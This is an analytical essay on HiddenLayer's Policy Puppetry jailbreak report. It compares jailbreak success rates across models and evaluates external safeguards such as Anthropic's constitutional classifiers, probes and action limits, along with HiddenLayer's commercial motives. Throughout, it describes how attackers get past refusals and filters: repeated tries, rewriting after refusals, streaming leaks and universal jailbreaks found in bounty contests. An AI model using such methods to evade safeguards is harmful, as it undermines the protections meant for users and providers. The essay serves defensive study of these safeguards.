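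The number of tries matters as much as the judge. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, in undisguised wording and at an ordinary randomness setting. On a single try, no judging procedure had found any harmful answers. After 100 tries, Qwen3-30B judged that half of the requests had received at least one harmful answer, and one researcher who read the answers put the figure at about 42%. For a model as weak as Llama 2, a "yes" in a table like HiddenLayer's could in principle result from repeated tries alone.

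### Newer models and unfamiliar attacks

The strongest commercial models now resist fixed templates well. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared four types of attack on two Anthropic models. Templates did worst, succeeding in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, while attacks that adapt to the model's refusals succeeded in roughly 5 to 9%. Templates were among the best attacks in the MLCommons results, and the difference probably has several causes. The two studies tested different models, and Franco counted an attempt as a success only if four of five AI judges agreed. Franco also reached the models through a hosted service, so filters outside the models may have stopped some attempts.

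Judging by Franco's results, a published template such as Policy Puppetry would probably fail against these models almost every time if sent unchanged, but an attacker who rewrites the request after each refusal still succeeds often enough to matter.

OpenAI has published figures that isolate the effect of training somewhat better. In the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. Astra's system card adds that the improvement holds over longer interactions and that internal and external testers contributed to the evidence. This large gain counts against any reading of HiddenLayer's argument that treats retraining as futile. However, the tests cover only cyberattacks, and OpenAI does not explain how closely the test attacks resemble those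 in the training data.

That resemblance is central to the wider question, but studies of new training methods often don't examine it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, for example, trained models on 100 harmful requests paired with jailbreak versions, then tested them on 100 other requests in the same format. A good score on such a test shows that the training carries over to new subjects, but not that it carries over to new kinds of jailbreak.

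*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It trained models on trick questions designed to catch careless reasoning and found that the models became more robust to jailbreaks in most settings. The gain was more consistent when ordinary safety training followed, although the models then refused more harmless requests. Models can evidently learn some general caution from material that doesn't look like an attack. But according to the paper's theory, the size of the benefit depends on the overlap between the surface changes in training and those in the test. If the theory is right, protection should fade as attacks become less familiar, which is a milder form of what HiddenLayer's argument implies.

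Skilled attackers look for those unfamiliar forms, and so far they have always found some. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But AISI's Xander Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Requests about biological misuse took 5 hours to get through, while other harmful requests took 10 minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the gains to developers' investment in safeguards. AISI tests those safeguards as a whole, including any filters around the model, so training accounts for only part of the increase.

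## External security layers and HiddenLayer's commercial interest

HiddenLayer recommended external security layers, which are software outside the model that checks its inputs, outputs or actions. The filters that AISI tests together with a model are one version of this. TechSpective likened such monitoring to an intrusion detection system, which watches a company's network for signs of a break-in. Sestito argued that the monitoring "doesn't rely on retraining or patching the model itself", so a company can respond to a new attack without waiting for the model's developer. A customer can also add a layer to a model that someone else built and that the customer can't retrain.

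### What each kind of layer can miss

An input check screens the user's message before it reaches the model and blocks it if it looks dangerous. This stops an attack early, but a request whose form hides its purpose can fool the check as well as the model.

An output check is a natural defence against Policy Puppetry because it reads the answer, and dangerous instructions are usually recognisable however the request was worded or formatted. But some answers look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the question. Timing is also a problem, because chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained an output check to predict after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful, and to stop the model once the prediction passed a threshold. The check can't take back text that the user has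 already read. In one of their tests, an engineering error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the check had flagged an answer.

Limits on actions matter for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a company's database. A program between the model and its tools permits only certain operations, whatever the model requests. If a shop's AI assistant has permission to look up orders but not to issue refunds, a jailbreak can't make it issue one. One commenter in *The Policy Puppetry Prompt* recommended this approach, arguing that the controls belong on the action and not on the model. Such limits work even when nobody recognises the attack. But they don't stop the model from writing harmful text, which was the danger in HiddenLayer's main demonstration, and they can't prevent the misuse of a permitted action, such as looking up a stranger's order.

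Most input and output checks are also models trained on examples, so they can fail to generalize to unfamiliar attacks, just as safety training can. "Without retraining" therefore means without retraining the main model, since someone still has to update the checks. Updating a check is a smaller job and can't make the main model worse at mathematics or conversation, though a badly tuned check will block harmless requests.

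An external security layer can also track users over time. Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), suggests investigating people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. This would matter most for attacks that work only occasionally. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of tries, every failure raises an alarm, and the provider closes the account after five failures. The attacker would then have a 77% chance (0.95^5) of losing the account before succeeding, although they could open another.

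### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published the most detailed measurements of such a layer almost three months before HiddenLayer's report. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language defining allowed and forbidden content. They had a language model generate examples of both, varied the examples by translating and rewording them, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on them. To cover a new danger, the team could edit the rules and generate new examples.

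Anthropic then tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and the model with classifiers blocked more than 95%. This is better evidence for HiddenLayer's premise than HiddenLayer's own table, because Anthropic reported the number of attempts and ran them with and without the classifiers. The attacks included many of the most effective ones known, so the 14% rate is a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary misuse. The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%. Claude also refused 0.38 percentage points more of the real conversations, but that was only 19 in a sample of 5,000, too few to rule out chance.

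Human attackers were harder to stop than machine-generated attacks. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts against an early version, none of the 183 active participants got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests for practical use. In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader helped the attackers by telling them whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also made their task easier by leaving the classifiers unchanged all week, so the result doesn't test the main advantage claimed for external layers.

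By January 2026 the company had developed a successor to this design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that the older design had missed two kinds of attack, partly because it judged requests and answers separately. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer alongside the request. This improved protection but used more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to that classifier.

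In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed while processing the text. The probe costs almost nothing to run. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the two judgements:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe and the classifier worked better together than either did alone because they tended to make different mistakes. A second layer adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first.

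| System | Attackers' queries | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would. The safeguards now clearly need much less computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much computing as the model itself.

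The gain in protection is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system had been no better than the older design, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and attackers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and the prize rules between tests. The final version is probably better, but one serious jailbreak is too little data to estimate by how much.

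Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own rebuilt version of the older design. Their 0.05% also counts every refusal in a month of real traffic, some of which may have been justified. The final system refused about one query in 2,000, so a layer of this kind need not annoy many users. However, it covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a filter for a subject with vaguer boundaries, such as hate speech, might do worse.

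Outside the prize contest, experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though this took great effort and automated tools. But an attacker who evades a filter may get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of advanced science questions while using two attacks of kinds the older design was vulnerable to. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggested that somebody could find a third attack that reduces accuracy less.

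### One model with two sets of safeguards

Later releases show that a developer can largely separate a model from its protection. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos. If the model is the same, most of the difference between the two products must lie in the software around it. Anthropic evidently doesn't trust safety training alone to make the model fit for general release.

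In Fable 5, the June 2026 version, Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered instead. This rate is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many queries and the safeguards covered more subjects. But even a rate well below 5% would affect many biologists and security engineers, whose ordinary work resembles what the filters are designed to catch. Releasing Mythos to approved organisations is one way to avoid this problem, but the protection now depends partly on how well Anthropic checks the applicants.

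### The charge of advertising

HiddenLayer sells the kind of security tool that its researchers recommended. McCauley and colleagues wrote that their attack reinforces the need for additional security tools "such as the HiddenLayer AI Security Platform", and they included a screenshot whose caption says it shows the platform detecting Policy Puppetry. The companion post of 29 April 2025 promotes the product more directly, describing the company's AISec Platform as "built for this moment" and ending with an invitation to request a demo. Chris Sestito, the chief executive, told TechSpective that companies and governments should adopt "dedicated AI security solutions" before attacks of this kind caused real harm.

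The criticism came from Hacker News commenters writing under user names. In *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, one called the report an "advertorial" for the platform. Another compared HiddenLayer to a window glass company that hires people to smash windows in the area. A third asked how the product would prevent such attacks, and whether it was just a few extra prompts that the models' developers hadn't thought of. None of them offered evidence about the product, so their charge rests entirely on what HiddenLayer itself published.

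The attack works regardless of HiddenLayer's commercial motive. HiddenLayer published its prompt, so Hacker News readers could try it within days, and Chen and colleagues could later measure its success rate. The window comparison is unfair in one respect, because HiddenLayer didn't create the weakness. But publishing a ready-made prompt gave it to attackers as well as researchers, and customers buy protection because of attackers.

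HiddenLayer's commercial interest is useful as a guide to where the report needs checking. The claim that language models are "incapable of truly self-monitoring" appears in the same sentence as the product's name, and it is one of the report's weakest. Cunningham and colleagues' probe, a very simple piece of software, makes the claim look weaker still because it detects harmful exchanges from the guarded model's own internal activity. That is a good argument for adding such software, but it contradicts the reason HiddenLayer gave.

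Another reply to the critics is that HiddenLayer's advice can't be mere salesmanship, because AI developers use external filters themselves. One Hacker News commenter noted in passing that the main chatbots don't rely purely on training. Anthropic uses classifiers, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also runs a quick filter for sensitive topics and sends what it catches to a check that takes more compute.

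This reply creates a difficulty for HiddenLayer, however. McCauley and colleagues don't say which of their 21 targets had a provider's filters running during the tests. Microsoft's Copilot is a finished product and may well have had some. If so, the attack's reported success there was a failure of external protection as well as of safety training. The experiment did not compare models with and without an outside layer, so it can't show that another layer would have stopped the attack. It could show at most that the existing protection was inadequate.

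### What HiddenLayer showed about its product

The report's only evidence about the product is a screenshot of the platform detecting Policy Puppetry. This was an easy test because HiddenLayer's researchers invented the attack and knew exactly what it looked like. For the same reason, a model's refusal of the published template proves little about its safety training. The screenshot also doesn't show whether the platform distinguishes attacks from harmless messages, since a detector that flagged every message would have passed the same test.

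A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Suppose a company's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That would produce about a thousand false alarms a day and at most ten real ones. If the detector alerted security staff, they would soon stop reading the alerts. If it blocked messages automatically, it would block about a thousand harmless messages a day. Neither the report nor the companion post gives a figure for false alarms.

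Neither describes a test against an attacker who knows the platform is there and adapts to it. Sestito wrote that the platform enables rapid detection "even as attacker techniques evolve", which is what such a test would measure. Anthropic's experience suggests that the claim needs this kind of test. The company paid people to attack its classifiers for thousands of hours, and determined attackers still got through several versions.

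Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells the models that its classifiers guard. But it published the number of attempts, the refusals, the costs and several embarrassing failures, so readers can discount claims that seem too generous. HiddenLayer's product may be as good or better, but readers can't tell from its April 2025 publications.

### Who should run the layer

Anthropic's evidence supports the claim that models able to give dangerous help need external security layers. HiddenLayer's customers face the narrower question of whether to buy one from a third party when the model's provider may already run its own.

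A model provider has advantages over an outside security company. It sees attacks on all its customers and can protect them all by updating one system. It can also read the model's internal activity, which a linear probe requires. An outside company that sees only the text going in and out of a closed model can't run such a probe, so it can't copy the part of Anthropic's design that uses the least compute and is one of the most useful.

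These advantages disappear when a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. Nine of the 21 models in HiddenLayer's table, from Meta, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, are open-weight. The developer can't put a filter around a copy it doesn't host, so the company running the model has to supply the protection itself. It can build or buy the layer, and because it has the weights, it can also train a probe.

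Customers also have their own rules. In HiddenLayer's separate demonstration, the policy format made a test chatbot give medical advice against its developer's instructions. A provider's weapons filter would not catch that, because medical advice is normally harmless. In *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, one reader suggested filtering out any message that looks like a policy file. Another objected that this would ruin a general chatbot, which programmers constantly ask about such files, and the first replied that it might still suit a chatbot with a narrow purpose. That seems right, since a clinic's patients have little reason to send it configuration files. The clinic, or whoever builds its chatbot, is best placed to know this. But they could easily write such a rule without buying a platform, and a fixed rule catches only the formats its author thought of.

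A third-party security product is easiest to justify for a company that runs open-weight models or many different models, has its own rules to enforce, and lacks the staff to build and maintain its own checks. HiddenLayer has published little evidence that its product would add much for a company that uses one well-guarded commercial model for low-risk work.

### Sales, investors and an unnamed customer

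HiddenLayer's business was small when the report came out. The Information's *For Startups Safeguarding AI Models, Revenue Remains Modest* found that corporate buyers had been slow to pay for protection of AI models. HiddenLayer had passed $5 million in annualised revenue, and its targets, as it described them to potential investors, were to finish 2024 at $10 million and 2025 at $30 million. A finding that every major model was vulnerable was clearly useful to a small company trying to increase its sales that quickly.

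On 2 September 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced a $100 million funding round and said that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had risen more than tenfold in a year. Chris Sestito told TechCrunch that it was now in the tens of millions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). Together, these statements imply that it was below $10 million a year earlier, several months after the Policy Puppetry report. The report therefore doesn't seem to have produced a large, immediate increase in sales, though it may have helped the company's reputation.

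The growth is poor evidence that the platform stops jailbreaks. Arghire explains in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* that the platform also helps companies find the AI systems they use, check their supply chain and simulate attacks. HiddenLayer doesn't say how much revenue each part brings in. Much of the new money will go to controls on AI agents. HiddenLayer says these controls flag and stop unauthorised actions as they happen, so they are closer to limits on actions than to the detection of suspicious prompts it promoted in April 2025.

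Microsoft's venture fund, M12, took part in the round, although HiddenLayer had listed Microsoft's Copilot as vulnerable. M12 and another firm had already led HiddenLayer's $50 million round in September 2023, according to SiliconANGLE, so the researchers were naming a product of an existing investor's parent company. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that money decided what went into the table, since Copilot appeared beside the products of seven other companies and leaving it out would have been conspicuous.

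HiddenLayer also says that it helps "a leading frontier model provider" secure more than 700 million weekly users. SiliconANGLE described the provider as a customer and noted that HiddenLayer did not name it. If the description is accurate, a company able to build its own filters chose to pay for outside help, which would be the best sign so far that a third party can add to a developer's safeguards. HiddenLayer has not disclosed what it does for the provider, so the work could be anything from filtering live conversations to testing models before release.
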